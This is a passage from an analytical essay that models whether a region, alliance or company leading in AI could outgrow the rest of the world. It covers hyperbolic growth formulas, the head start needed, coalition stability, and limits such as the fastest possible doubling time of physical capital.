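A leader whose only advantage is better software loses most of that lead at r = 0.9 and pulls far ahead at r = 1.4. At Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, the regions diverge, but the 27 trillion-fold improvement involved is too large for the result to have much practical meaning. The claim that a small software lead will become overwhelming therefore requires r to be well above 1.

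The result also depends on λ. With Chan and colleagues' figures of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the leader would need only about a 1,200-fold improvement to reach 99 percent.

A leader with more compute depends much less on r. Even at r = 0.9, where growth slows down, twice the compute leads to software 17 times as efficient, and therefore to 33 times as much AI research labor. An argument based on a lead in chips can therefore hold even under a pessimistic estimate of r, at least until the follower obtains more chips.

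Once output and chip research feed back into growth, how much r matters depends on who designs the region's chips. Suppose AI does all of a region's software research and 5 percent of its other work. If the region designs its own chips, the multi-sector sum is 1.22 with a software r of 0.9 and 1.72 with an r of 1.4, so growth explodes either way. If it buys chips designed in another region, the sums are 0.97 and 1.47, so growth explodes only with the higher r.

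## Work out the head start required

The required head start depends on the leader's situation, and a real leader rarely faces a single rival that differs from it only in size. It may face the rest of the world combined, or a smaller rival that invests more. It may start years before the others, or be a company with a tiny fraction of the world's factories.

It also depends on ε. The calculations below use ε = 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and ε = 0.39, which follows from Chan and colleagues' estimates for AI software. The lower value is also more realistic for a whole economy, given the upper limit of 1/2 derived earlier.

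### Same law and same start date

If isolated regions all start accelerating on the same day under the same growth law, the largest blows up first, however small its lead over the next largest.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe the same outcome in a market where customers arrive one at a time and choose among several competitors. A competitor with n customers wins the next one with a probability proportional to α × n^p, where α is its intrinsic attractiveness. If p is above 1, one competitor eventually wins every new customer. The power p corresponds to 1 + ε, so this is the hyperbolic case. Each competitor can be treated as a separate growth process, and the first to reach infinity is the one that eventually wins every new customer.

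The head start required depends on whether the other countries trade with one another. In Davidson's example in the Forethought essay, the United States has 25 percent of world output and all other countries trade as a bloc with 75 percent. The bloc is larger, so the American share tends to zero. With ε equal to 1, it falls to 17 percent by the time the bloc has doubled its output, and to 1 percent once the bloc has grown 49-fold. If the other countries stayed isolated instead, 25 percent would be enough for the United States to outgrow each of them, because the next largest economy, China, produces only about 20 percent. A leader can therefore be sure of outgrowing everyone only if it has more than half of world output.

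This rule applies only if the bloc's members share ideas and build up machines together, because otherwise the bloc doesn't follow the growth law as a single region. Selling one another finished goods might not be enough. The gain from pooling also depends on ε. Three equal economies that merge triple their growth rate if ε is 1, but raise it by only 53 percent if ε is 0.39.

Davidson doubts that a country with less than half of world output could trade its way above half. Such a country has little bargaining power, because its share of world output would become negligible if it stopped trading. Trading partners would also find it natural to split the gains so that everyone's share stays constant, and a century of trade has not given the United States a majority. A country with more than half could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world, so it can hold out for deals that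 preserve its lead.

Davidson considers two ways to get above half of world output. One is a growth spurt from leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold while the rest of the world did not grow, the United States would have 73 percent. The same increase would give China 67 percent. The other is an alliance. The United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together have about 50.5 percent by Davidson's rounded figures, so the bloc would lose its majority if any one of them left.

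A leader with only a bare majority of world output also pulls ahead slowly. The table shows how much it has to grow before it produces 99 percent of world output.

| Leader's starting share | Growth needed, ε = 1 | Growth needed, ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% (the alliance) | 4,900-fold | 16 million-fold |
| 60% | 196-fold | 5,700-fold |
| 67% (China after the spurt) | 98-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 73% (United States after the spurt) | 59-fold | 440-fold |

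If growth stops before the leader has grown this much, a starting share just over half is not enough.

A leader that stops trading also has to replace its imports. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade cuts output to a third everywhere, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. In the model, the break also triples the time left before the blow-up if ε is 1, and lengthens it by about half if ε is 0.39.

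The assumption that output falls by the same proportion everywhere matters. If a leader with 60 percent of world output sees its output fall to a third of its previous level while the rest of the world's falls only to a half, the leader loses its majority and the two sides end up equal. Davidson thinks a gradual decoupling is more likely, where the leader's output grows more slowly for a while but never falls.

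### A smaller region that is more efficient

A smaller region can make up for its size with a higher k. It blows up first if

k of the smaller / k of the larger > (output of the larger / output of the smaller)^ε

The table gives the advantage in k that a smaller region needs.

| Larger region's output relative to the smaller's | ε = 1 | ε = 0.39 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.1 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
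| 3 times | 3 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| 8 times | 8 | 2.25 | 1.23 |
| 99 times | 99 | 6.0 | 1.58 |

Size protects a leader much less when ε is low. Suppose that λ is 1 and each region spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, so k is proportional to that fraction. If the larger region spends 3 percent, a rival a third of its size must spend more than 9 percent to win when ε is 1, but only 4.6 percent when ε is 0.39. The larger region could respond by raising its own spending, so the rival's advantage in k lasts only as long as it spends a larger fraction on research.

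At the extremes, only one of the two factors matters. When ε is zero, the region with the higher k always grows faster, whatever its size. Gottfried and Grosskinsky consider a market where a competitor's pull rises exponentially with its number of customers, which is steeper than any power. They find that if the market is large, starting sizes determine the likely winner and differences in intrinsic attractiveness have no effect.

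Regions may also differ in ε, for instance because one has automated more of its research. The blow-up time is 1/(ε × g₀), so the region with the larger product of ε and current growth rate g₀ blows up first. For example, a region growing at 8 percent with an ε of 0.5 blows up after 25 years, while one with an ε of 0.25 takes 33 years even though it is growing faster today, at 12 percent.

A higher exponent can make up for an enormous difference in size. Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite a result for two competitors with equal α, in which one with an exponent of 1.5 and 250 customers breaks even against one with an exponent of 1.25 and a million customers. So a forecast based on output shares alone is unreliable if the regions have automated their research to different degrees.

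### An earlier start

A small region might develop AGI and start accelerating years before the others. To stay ahead, it has to match their combined output by the time they start accelerating too, assuming they pool their resources and follow the same growth law.

Suppose the small region has a third of the output of the rest of the world, and the rest will grow at 10 percent a year when it starts accelerating. If ε is 1, the small region starts out growing at 3.3 percent a year. If the rest of the world's output stays constant, the small region needs 20 years to triple its own output and catch up. If ε is 0.39, it starts out growing at 6.5 percent a year and needs about 14 years.

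In general, if R is the ratio of the larger region's output to the smaller's and g is the larger region's growth rate when it starts, the head start has to be longer than

(R^ε − 1) / (ε × g)

If both regions start together, their blow-up times also differ by this amount. The early starter has to begin at least that much sooner to reach its blow-up first.

Waiting regions will probably keep growing, which makes the required head start longer. If the rest of the world grows at 3 percent a year before it starts accelerating, the small region needs 25 years instead of 20 when ε is 1, and 19 instead of 14 when ε is 0.39.

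The required time is inversely proportional to g, so a short lead is decisive only if growth is already very fast. The next table keeps the 1 to 3 ratio and again assumes that the rest does not grow.

| Larger region's growth rate when it starts | Head start needed, ε = 1 | Head start needed, ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 67 years | 46 years |
| 10% a year | 20 years | 14 years |
| 30% a year | 6.7 years | 4.6 years |
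| 100% a year | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 400% a year | 6 months | 4 months |

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, too, the nation that leads in AI and robotics could gain a decisive advantage only if the industrial expansion is fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then much of industry. He argues that growth could then be fast enough for a six-month lead to let China, or perhaps even a country as small as Israel, outgrow the rest of the world, provided that nobody attacks or embargoes it.

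For a region with 1 percent of world output, this means growing 99-fold in six months. At a constant growth rate, its output would have to double every four weeks. If growth accelerates, it can start more slowly. An initial growth rate that would double output in 4.2 months is enough if ε is 1, or in 1.9 months if ε is 0.39. Kokotajlo withdrew one version of the example, in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's compute, because he thought the United States would catch up quickly. That fits the earlier result that more compute can make up for much less efficient software.

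Equal output is the right test only when output alone determines growth. If technology and capital count separately, an early starter that matches the rest of the world's output will probably have better technology and less capital, and may be able to pull ahead even from slightly lower output. However, the rest of the world can study what the early starter sells, so it may not have to start from scratch.

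### A company against the rest of the world

The appendix to the Forethought essay discusses whether a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its rivals, then defend it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable regulation or sabotaging competitors. By then AI would do far more cognitive work than people, so the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labor.

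The company would still have few factories and robots. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual output, so the company could not buy a majority. It would need to acquire capital that reproduces itself and expand it before a rival automated AI research and obtained a similar number of chips. Davidson assumes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in that time, more than everyone else has.

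Davidson originally expected slower doubling. He estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

A commenter on the essay asked why Davidson used the doubling time just after AGI, since growth should be much faster later in the intelligence explosion. The commenter added that capital would not need to double every month from the start. If its growth rate doubles with every three doublings of capital, an initial doubling time of about 2.4 months is enough. The hyperbolic formula gives the same result. If the growth rate doubles when capital rises eightfold, ε is 1/3, and growing 512-fold in nine months then requires an initial rate of 29 percent a month, or a doubling time of 2.4 months.

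Davidson's estimate had relied on learning by doing. If the rest of the world gets AGI while it still has more physical capital, its next doubling will produce more machines than the company has ever built. The rest of the world will therefore learn more about making machines and end up with both more capital and better technology. Davidson later realized that this argument treats the number of machines built as the only source of progress and leaves out the contribution of the company's AI labor.

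Davidson now measures the head start from when AI software progress stops accelerating, since a rival's AI can catch up only after that. By then the company has better AI and has had longer to experiment with robots. It also doubles its capital repeatedly and can learn from each doubling, whereas the rest of the world could build the same amount of capital in a fraction of one doubling. Davidson added a note to the Forethought essay saying that the outcome now seems more plausible, though he said in the discussion that he would still bet against it.

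The scenario he then found most plausible has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and an initial doubling time of about a month. If the doubling time stayed constant, the company would finish with $16 trillion, 4 percent of the rest of the world's $400 trillion. To reach $400 trillion in six months, it needs an ε of at least 0.17, meaning that the growth rate doubles after every six or so doublings of capital. That acceleration is modest, so the initial doubling time of one month is the more doubtful assumption.

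Davidson also sketched a fuller simulation that tracks physical capital, AI labor and the technology for making capital separately for each side. Technology sets how quickly capital doubles, and it improves according to

growth rate of technology = (K^a × C^b)^λ × A^(−β)

Here K is physical capital, C is AI labor, A is technology, and a and b add up to 1. The modeler supplies the path of AI labor, based on a forecast of how far and how fast AI software will improve. The weight a measures how much progress depends on building and testing machines rather than on thinking. Davidson's original argument amounts to setting a to 1.

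This weight largely decides the result. Suppose the company has 1/400 of the rest of the world's capital. To match the rest of the world's research on machines, it needs 13 times as much AI labor as the rest of the world if a is 0.3, 400 times as much if a is 0.5, and 1.2 million times as much if a is 0.7. For a very fast software explosion, Davidson compares a six-month lead to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. If that counts as 4,000 times the labor, the company does more research than the rest of the world when a is below about 0.58. Davidson also expects the company's researchers to be smarter, which the comparison leaves out.

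Existing companies could slow the process. ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI could find a way around this, perhaps by buying ASML or paying its suppliers to switch customers. Davidson replies that rebuilding ASML's capacity would still take months. In the original nine-month calculation, a two-month delay means two fewer doublings and leaves the company with $128 trillion, less than a third of what the rest of the world has.

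According to the Forethought essay, a company is better coordinated than a country, so it can more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up. But its own government would have strong national security reasons to intervene as the company gained industrial power.

### Chance and small leads

In the deterministic model, a region that is ahead by any amount wins. Real research depends partly on luck, and Li and colleagues calculate how much luck can shift the blow-up date. If each of their randomly timed improvements raises software efficiency by a fraction h, the standard deviation of the blow-up time, divided by its average, is

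√((1 − q) / (1 + q)), where q = (1 + h)^(−ε)

With ε at 0.39 and improvements of 10 percent, q is 0.964 and the relative spread is 14 percent. If software efficiency initially doubles in about 4.5 months, the average blow-up time is 17.0 months, with a standard deviation of 2.3 months.

Suppose a follower is one 10 percent improvement behind, so the leader's software is 1.1 times as efficient. The follower's average blow-up time is longer by a factor of 1.1^0.39, or 3.8 percent, which is only about 20 days. If chance affects the two regions independently, the difference between their blow-up times has a standard deviation of 3.3 months. A normal approximation then gives the follower a 42 percent chance of blowing up first.

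Li and colleagues model a single region, so this race between two regions is an inference from their result. The next table covers other leads and sizes of improvement, with ε still at 0.39 and equal compute in both regions.

| Leader's software efficiency relative to the follower's | Follower wins, 1% improvements | Follower wins, 10% improvements | Follower wins, improvements that double efficiency |
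|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 28% | 42% | 47% |
| 1.5 times | 0.6% | 21% | 38% |
| 2 times | under 0.1% | 8% | 30% |
| 10 times | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% |

A leader with software twice as efficient is almost certain to win if progress consists of many small steps, but loses three times in ten if progress comes in a few breakthroughs. The size of a typical improvement is unknown, and Li and colleagues treat h as a free parameter.

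The odds depend only on the current ratio between the regions. A region that is 10 percent ahead shortly before the blow-up is as likely to lose as one that was 10 percent ahead at the start. This follows from Li and colleagues' proof that the relative spread of a single region's remaining time stays constant. Late leads are still usually safer, because leads tend to widen as growth speeds up.

The model probably understates the role of luck, since Li and colleagues show that improvements of mixed sizes make the blow-up date less predictable than equal ones with the same average blow-up time. But it may overstate luck if both regions benefit from the same published discoveries, because they then share good and bad luck, and chance is less likely to change their order.

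Luck also fades if each improvement adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, proves a result for two competitors in the customer market described earlier. Suppose there are t customers at the start, and the leader has

t/2 + z × √(t / (4p − 2))

of them. As t grows, its chance of ending up permanently ahead approaches the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. What counts is therefore the size of the lead relative to the square root of the market. With p at 1.39, a competitor that starts with 10 percent more customers than its rival loses about 33 percent of the time in a market of 100, 8 percent of the time in a market of 1,000, and almost never in a market of 10,000.

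This also makes the majority rule more secure for large, diversified economies. In the model in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018), a competitor that starts with more than half of a large market very probably never falls much below its starting share. An economy with thousands of independent research projects resembles such a market, because good and bad luck average out. A race between two AI developers that depends on a few breakthroughs is closer to the model of Li and colleagues, so a small lead is much less secure there.

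### The coalition problem

A group that tries to use the majority rule faces a difficulty, because the rule also applies within the group. In the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Any 51 could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that no group ever outgrows the rest.

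Davidson gives four reasons why the threat might not stop them:

- They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, even though a coup makes a later one against them more likely.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, might unite the bloc, and no smaller group within it might have a comparable cause.
- AI might make it possible to commit credibly to never splitting again.
- The bloc might be a single country, whose government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

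Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing. Government power does remove the problem for a country, as long as the government keeps control of the economy while it transforms. It doesn't help an alliance of sovereign states, the case he considers most likely. Technology that lets 51 people credibly commit to not splitting would also let all 100 credibly commit to not excluding anyone.

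Without such commitments, the outcome depends on which coalitions can hold together. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies this for political power. A ruling coalition must be strong enough to defeat any alternative, and it must be self-enforcing, meaning that no group within it could break away and become the new ruling coalition.

We can apply this to parties of nearly, but not exactly, equal size. Two parties cannot form a stable coalition, because the slightly larger one can outgrow the other. Three parties can, because although any two could outgrow the third, the smaller of the two would then be outgrown itself, so it refuses to join. Four, five or six parties are unstable because three of them can break away and form a stable coalition of their own. The next stable sizes are 7, 15, 31 and 63.

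Among 100 such parties, a coalition of 51 would therefore fall apart, because 31 of its members, a majority, could leave and form a stable coalition of their own. A coalition of 63 would hold together and could outgrow the other 37. So foresight does not necessarily protect the minority, though it favors a larger coalition than the bare majority in Davidson's example. This reasoning assumes that everyone looks ahead to the end and expects everyone else to do so.

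The amount of growth required also limits how often the process can repeat. With ε at 0.39, a bloc of 51 has to grow about 2.6 million-fold to reach 99 percent of output, and a group of 26 within it would then have to grow another 2.7 million-fold to outgrow the remaining 25 by the same margin. The two rounds together would require about seven trillion-fold growth. The coalition of 63 needs only about 2,700-fold growth to reach 99 percent against the other 37, so it could finish well before a bare majority completed its first round.

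## Put limits on growth and see how long the lead lasts

Factories take time to build more factories, so no region can double its output overnight. The energy and materials within a region's reach are also finite. These limits keep the leading region's share of total output below one and determine how long a large share can last.

### A fastest possible doubling time

Suppose that both regions follow the same growth path with a fixed time lag τ, and that output can never double in less than some time d. The ratio of their outputs is the factor by which the leader has grown over the last τ years. At top speed the leader fits τ/d doublings into that period, so the ratio stops rising at

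Y₁/Y₂ = 2^(τ/d)

A leader with a share s of combined output produces s/(1 − s) times as much as the follower. Setting this equal to 2^(τ/d) gives the lag that the share requires:

τ = d × log₂(s/(1 − s))

This is 3.2 doublings for 90 percent, 6.6 for 99 percent and 10 for 99.9 percent.

| Fastest doubling time | Lag for 90% | Lag for 99% | Lag for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6.3 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
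| One year | 3.2 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| One month | 3.2 months | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| One week | 22 days | 46 days | 70 days |

A leader six months ahead needs output to double every 27 days to reach a 99 percent share, or every 58 days to reach 90 percent. If output never doubles in less than a year, the leader's share peaks at 59 percent.

The lag in these formulas is a lag in output, so a country whose AI models are six months ahead of its rival's may have no lead if the rival has more factories.

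Once both regions reach the maximum growth rate, they grow exponentially, so being larger no longer makes the leader grow faster. Suppose the leader is 128 times as large as the follower but then consumes so much of its output that it grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year, while the follower reinvests everything and grows at 80 percent. The follower overtakes it after about 12 years.

### Davidson's 14-year lag

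The footnote to the Forethought essay applies this formula to a leader that produces 50 percent more than the follower. Davidson rounds the lag up from 13.7 to 14 years. With two-year doublings, the unrounded lag gives a ratio of 116 instead of 128, and the leader still has 99 percent of the combined output.

The footnote uses today's growth rate of 3 percent for both regions, but under a hyperbolic law the smaller region grows more slowly. With ε equal to 1, the lag is 16.7 years if the leader grows at 3 percent and 11.1 years if the follower does. With two-year doublings, these lags give leader-to-follower ratios of 323 and 47, or leader's shares of 99.7 and 97.9 percent. With ε equal to 0.39, the lags are 14.6 and 12.5 years, which are closer to Davidson's figure. The footnote's approximation is good enough for his point.

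His assumption about timing matters more. In the footnote, the follower reaches every stage of growth, including the automation of its workforce, 14 years after the leader. If AGI instead arrives in both regions on the same date, most of the lag disappears because the follower then grows much faster. At one doubling a year, it needs only seven months to grow by 50 percent. The leader still produces 50 percent more, and its share rises only if growth speeds up further.

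How far the share rises then depends on how much faster growth can get. Let g₀ be the leader's growth rate when both regions automate, g_max the fastest possible growth rate, and R₀ the ratio of outputs at the start. If growth follows the hyperbolic law until it reaches top speed, the ratio peaks at

exp((g_max/g₀) × (R₀^ε − 1)/ε)

The next table assumes that the leader's output initially doubles in a year, with ε at 0.39.

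| Leader's share when both automate | Lag | Peak share if output can double in four months | Peak share if output can double in one month | Peak share if output can double in one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 11 days | 51.5% | 56% | 74% |
| 60% | 7.6 months | 79% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 67% | 14 months | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 73% | 21 months | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

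An alliance with a bare majority never comes close to outgrowing the rest of the world, even if output can eventually double every week. A leader with 60 percent succeeds if growth can reach about twelve times its rate just after automation, but not if it can reach only three times that rate.

The exponent ε hardly affects these peaks. For a leader with 60 percent, (R₀^ε − 1)/ε lies between 0.41 and 0.50 for every ε between zero and 1. But ε strongly affects how much the leader must grow before it reaches top speed. To make growth twelve times faster, output has to rise 12-fold if ε is 1, about 585-fold if ε is 0.39, and 36 million-fold if ε is 1/7, the value in the earlier example of a whole economy. If the leader runs out of resources before reaching that speed, its share peaks at a lower level.

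### Delays inside the loop

One reason for a top speed is that every round of improvement takes time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It might be the time needed to design, train and deploy the next AI model, or the time a factory needs to produce the equipment for another factory.

The generation time differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round adds. A loop that doubles its input every second and one that quadruples its input every two seconds have the same doubling time, but the first has half the generation time. If each round takes the same time but multiplies output by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls toward zero while the generation time stays the same.

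A shrinking doubling time does not prove that there is a blow-up date. If the rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so output is still finite then.

With a floor on the generation time, the regions' shares depend on what each round adds:

- If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear and the ratio of outputs tends to 1.
- If each round adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential and the ratio levels off, as in the formula for a fastest doubling time. Rounds that take one month and add 50 percent, for example, make output double every 1.7 months.
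- If the percentage itself keeps rising with output, growth remains superexponential and the leader's share tends to one, but not by a finite date.

Ord finds the fixed-percentage case quite plausible for AI. In that scenario, AI capability first grows at the steady pace that human researchers can sustain. Growth accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, then settles at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, capability levels off. The ratio between two regions on this path would stay constant at first, then rise, hold steady at 2^(τ/d), and fall back as the follower caught up.

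Li and colleagues prove a matching result for a delay of fixed length in software research. They suppose that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a time D, when developers have deployed it, whereas new ideas become harder to find immediately. In the notation used so far, software efficiency A then follows

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (C × A(t − D))^λ

A^β rises at a rate proportional to A(t − D)^λ, so over any period of length D, the rate depends only on the values of A in the period before. If those values were finite, A rises by a finite amount, and the same is true of every later period. A therefore never blows up, whatever the value of r.

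If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. Li and colleagues show that

log(log A) / t tends to log(r) / D

In the long run, the logarithm of A therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by r in each period of length D. This is called doubly exponential growth, and it explains the earlier result that with a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of software efficiency doubles about every six months.

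Suppose the leader is exactly one delay ahead. The logarithm of its efficiency eventually becomes r times the follower's, so with r at 1.39, the leader's efficiency grows by nearly 14 orders of magnitude while the follower's grows by 10. The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's rises without limit, and the leader's share of AI research labor tends to one. But the follower's efficiency is always a nonzero fraction of the leader's, so its share never reaches zero.

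The theorem applies only if all the feedback passes through the delay. Li and colleagues point out that it does not cover a system with an additional instantaneous loop. A few fast loops may not matter much, though. Ord expects the fastest improvements, such as redesigning the software around a model, to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves.

### How fast physical capital could double

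The fastest doubling time for software is a poor guide to how quickly factories, power stations and robots can double, and these make up most of what a leader would need to dominate world output. Davidson's estimates of the doubling time for physical capital range from about a year just after AGI to weeks at the limits of technology, so the lag that a leader needs could be anywhere from years to a few months or less.

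The most detailed evidence for the one-year figure comes from Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses official American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and data on how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. From these, Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate, which is how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything. The calculation assumes that robots and AI do all the work, but that production methods otherwise stay as they are today.

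The cost of the robots matters little. At $30 an hour, a humanoid robot working almost around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so a robot that costs $30,000 pays for itself in six weeks. The economy grows much more slowly than that payback time suggests because it also has to build steel mills, machine tools and power stations.

The next table adds Binder's other costs one at a time. The last column applies the formula for the lag to his growth rates. All figures assume factories run day and night, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

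| Costs included | Doubling time | Lag needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 9.8 months | 5.4 years |
| Plus robots and computing hardware | 10.5 months | 5.8 years |
| Plus poorer ores and replacing fossil fuels | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| Plus construction delays | 14 months | 7.8 years |
| Plus consumption | 26 months | 14.4 years |

Without any pauses, the last row would improve to a doubling time of 15 months and a lag of about eight years. The allowance for consumption comes from a standard model of saving, and Binder considers its size uncertain. Rivalry could push saving up. In his example, two countries of equal size could each grow at a continuous rate of 80 percent a year by reinvesting everything, but only one does so, while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

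Energy might be a tighter constraint than the table suggests. Binder estimates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. In a fully electrified economy, the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to about 17 months with nuclear power, or about 18 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, before accounting for construction delays and consumption. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

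Growth would also start below these rates. The American economy produces too many services and consumer goods, and too little machinery and metal, to expand at full speed. Binder calculates the fastest transition that keeps consumption from falling, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If half of output is saved and the construction delay averages six months, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

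A region that already has more heavy industry would get through this transition sooner, so shares of current output can be a misleading measure of which region is ahead. Regions may also differ in their maximum growth rate. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data but expects China's rate to be somewhat higher than America's, because its production uses more labor and less capital. Under exponential growth, even a small permanent difference in rates would eventually outweigh a lag.

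#### Faster methods

Today's production methods suit an economy where labor is expensive and capital grows slowly. With cheap robots and rapid growth, it would be profitable to build simpler machines that wear out sooner, and to leave out offices and anything else needed only by human workers. Binder estimates that such changes would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology, before allowing for consumption. Some older methods would also help. American production in 1947 used more workers and less capital per unit of output, and with free labor it could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as production does today.

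At these speeds, a leader would still need a lead of 2.2 to 4.4 years to reach a 99 percent share. A six-month lead would give it a peak share of only 63 to 74 percent. Anyone who claims that a lead of a few months is decisive therefore has to assume production technology that does not exist yet.

New technology could certainly make machines more productive, but construction delays limit how much that helps. Binder shows this with an economy that has a single kind of capital. Each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and each new unit starts working after a delay L. The growth rate g then satisfies

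g = a × exp(−g × L)

The exponential term appears because the capital that starts working today comes from the economy of L years ago, which was smaller. The table shows the effect of a six-month delay.

| New capital per unit of capital each year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 44 days |
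| 1,000 | 6 hours | 27 days |

Making capital a thousand times more productive shortens the doubling time from a year to about four weeks. Doubling every week would require each unit of capital to produce about 2.4 billion units a year. So however productive the machines were, doubling within a week or two would require cutting construction times from months to days or weeks. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as close to the best current practice for a large plant. Capital goes into a building gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time.

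#### Disagreement about the limit

Some of Binder's readers expect faster growth. One commenter had made a cruder estimate for a machine shop that copies itself, also starting with a doubling time of about a year. Running the shop day and night, using shorter-lived equipment and making everything five times smaller cut this to five weeks. The smaller size helped most, because many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. The tiny factories would multiply first and build full-sized goods later. Nobody has built such an economy, and the commenter named exceptions that do not scale this way, such as ovens and electric motors.

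Living things reproduce faster still. A commenter on Forethought's essay about the industrial explosion points out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and imagines engineered organisms that merge into large biological robots. Fruit flies show that complex machinery can copy itself within days, but not that it can also make chips, steel or power stations that fast. They also feed on biomass that something else has to produce.

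Other readers expect computer chips to slow growth. Advanced chips are complex to produce and have long lead times, so one commenter thinks they could well be the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that building more plants in advance can make up for long lead times. He has not studied the sector in detail, and acknowledges that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his data. His model also assumes that an AI worker needs roughly as much computation as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, chips could slow growth considerably, though he expects efficiency gains to solve that before long.

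The widest disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that they are implicitly predicting that machines will not replace all human labor, since physical capital could otherwise double far faster. If people keep some essential tasks, the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe would hold growth back. If growth never exceeded 10 percent a year, output would take more than seven years to double, and a leader would need to be about 48 years ahead to reach 99 percent.

 

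Binder's calculation is good evidence that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. The evidence for doubling within weeks is much weaker, since it rests on small-scale machinery that nobody has built and on organisms that do not make industrial goods.

### A ceiling on output

A maximum growth rate limits the leader's share but lets it keep that share indefinitely, whereas a ceiling on output makes the lead temporary. The leader stops growing once it has exhausted the possibilities of technology and the resources it controls. The follower keeps growing at full speed and reaches its own ceiling τ years later. From then on, each region's output depends on the resources it holds. If the leader has 60 percent of them, it ends up with about 60 percent of combined output, however dominant it was before.

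In Davidson's example, the follower is 14 years behind the leader, output doubles every two years, and the two have equal resources. When the leader stops growing, it produces 128 times as much as the follower. The leader's share then falls as follows:

| Years after the leader stops growing | Ratio of outputs | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 99.2% |
| 4 | 32 | 97% |
| 8 | 8 | 89% |
| 12 | 2 | 67% |
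| 14 | 1 | 50% |

The leader's share stays above a level s for

τ − d × log₂(s/(1 − s))

after it stops growing. With a six-month lag and monthly doublings, it stays above 90 percent for 2.8 months. With weekly doublings, it does so for 5.3 months. Faster growth brings the window closer to the full length of the lag, but cannot extend it beyond that. Any time the leader spent at a high share while still growing comes on top.

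A real economy would probably slow down gradually, so the ratio would start to fall before the leader stopped growing. Suppose growth follows a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. If the lag is six doublings, the ratio is close to 64 early on but falls to 32.5 by the time the leader reaches half its ceiling.

The two regions may also have different ceilings. Ord lists several limits that could stop AI from improving, including those of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data, or the AI system that began the process. If the leader got stuck with an inferior design, a follower with a better one could overtake it.

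Even a short lead could matter. An episode of Forethought's podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggests that producing twice as much as a rival could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. In the model, the leader keeps a twofold lead until one doubling time before the follower catches up. The leader could make its dominance permanent by claiming unowned resources in that time, above all solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth.

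## Let the follower copy the leader

A follower that can copy the leader can catch up before the leader reaches a ceiling. How much copying helps depends on whether it gets faster as the leader's growth does, so two followers equally far behind today could end up in very different positions once growth accelerates.

Let A₁ be the leader's technology, A₂ the follower's, Q the ratio A₁/A₂, and g the growth rate of A₁. Suppose first that each region's output is proportional to its technology.

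### Shared ideas

If every idea is available everywhere at once, both regions use the same technology and the research of both improves it. Each region's growth rate then depends on combined output:

growth rate of Y₁ = growth rate of Y₂ = k × (Y₁ + Y₂)^ε

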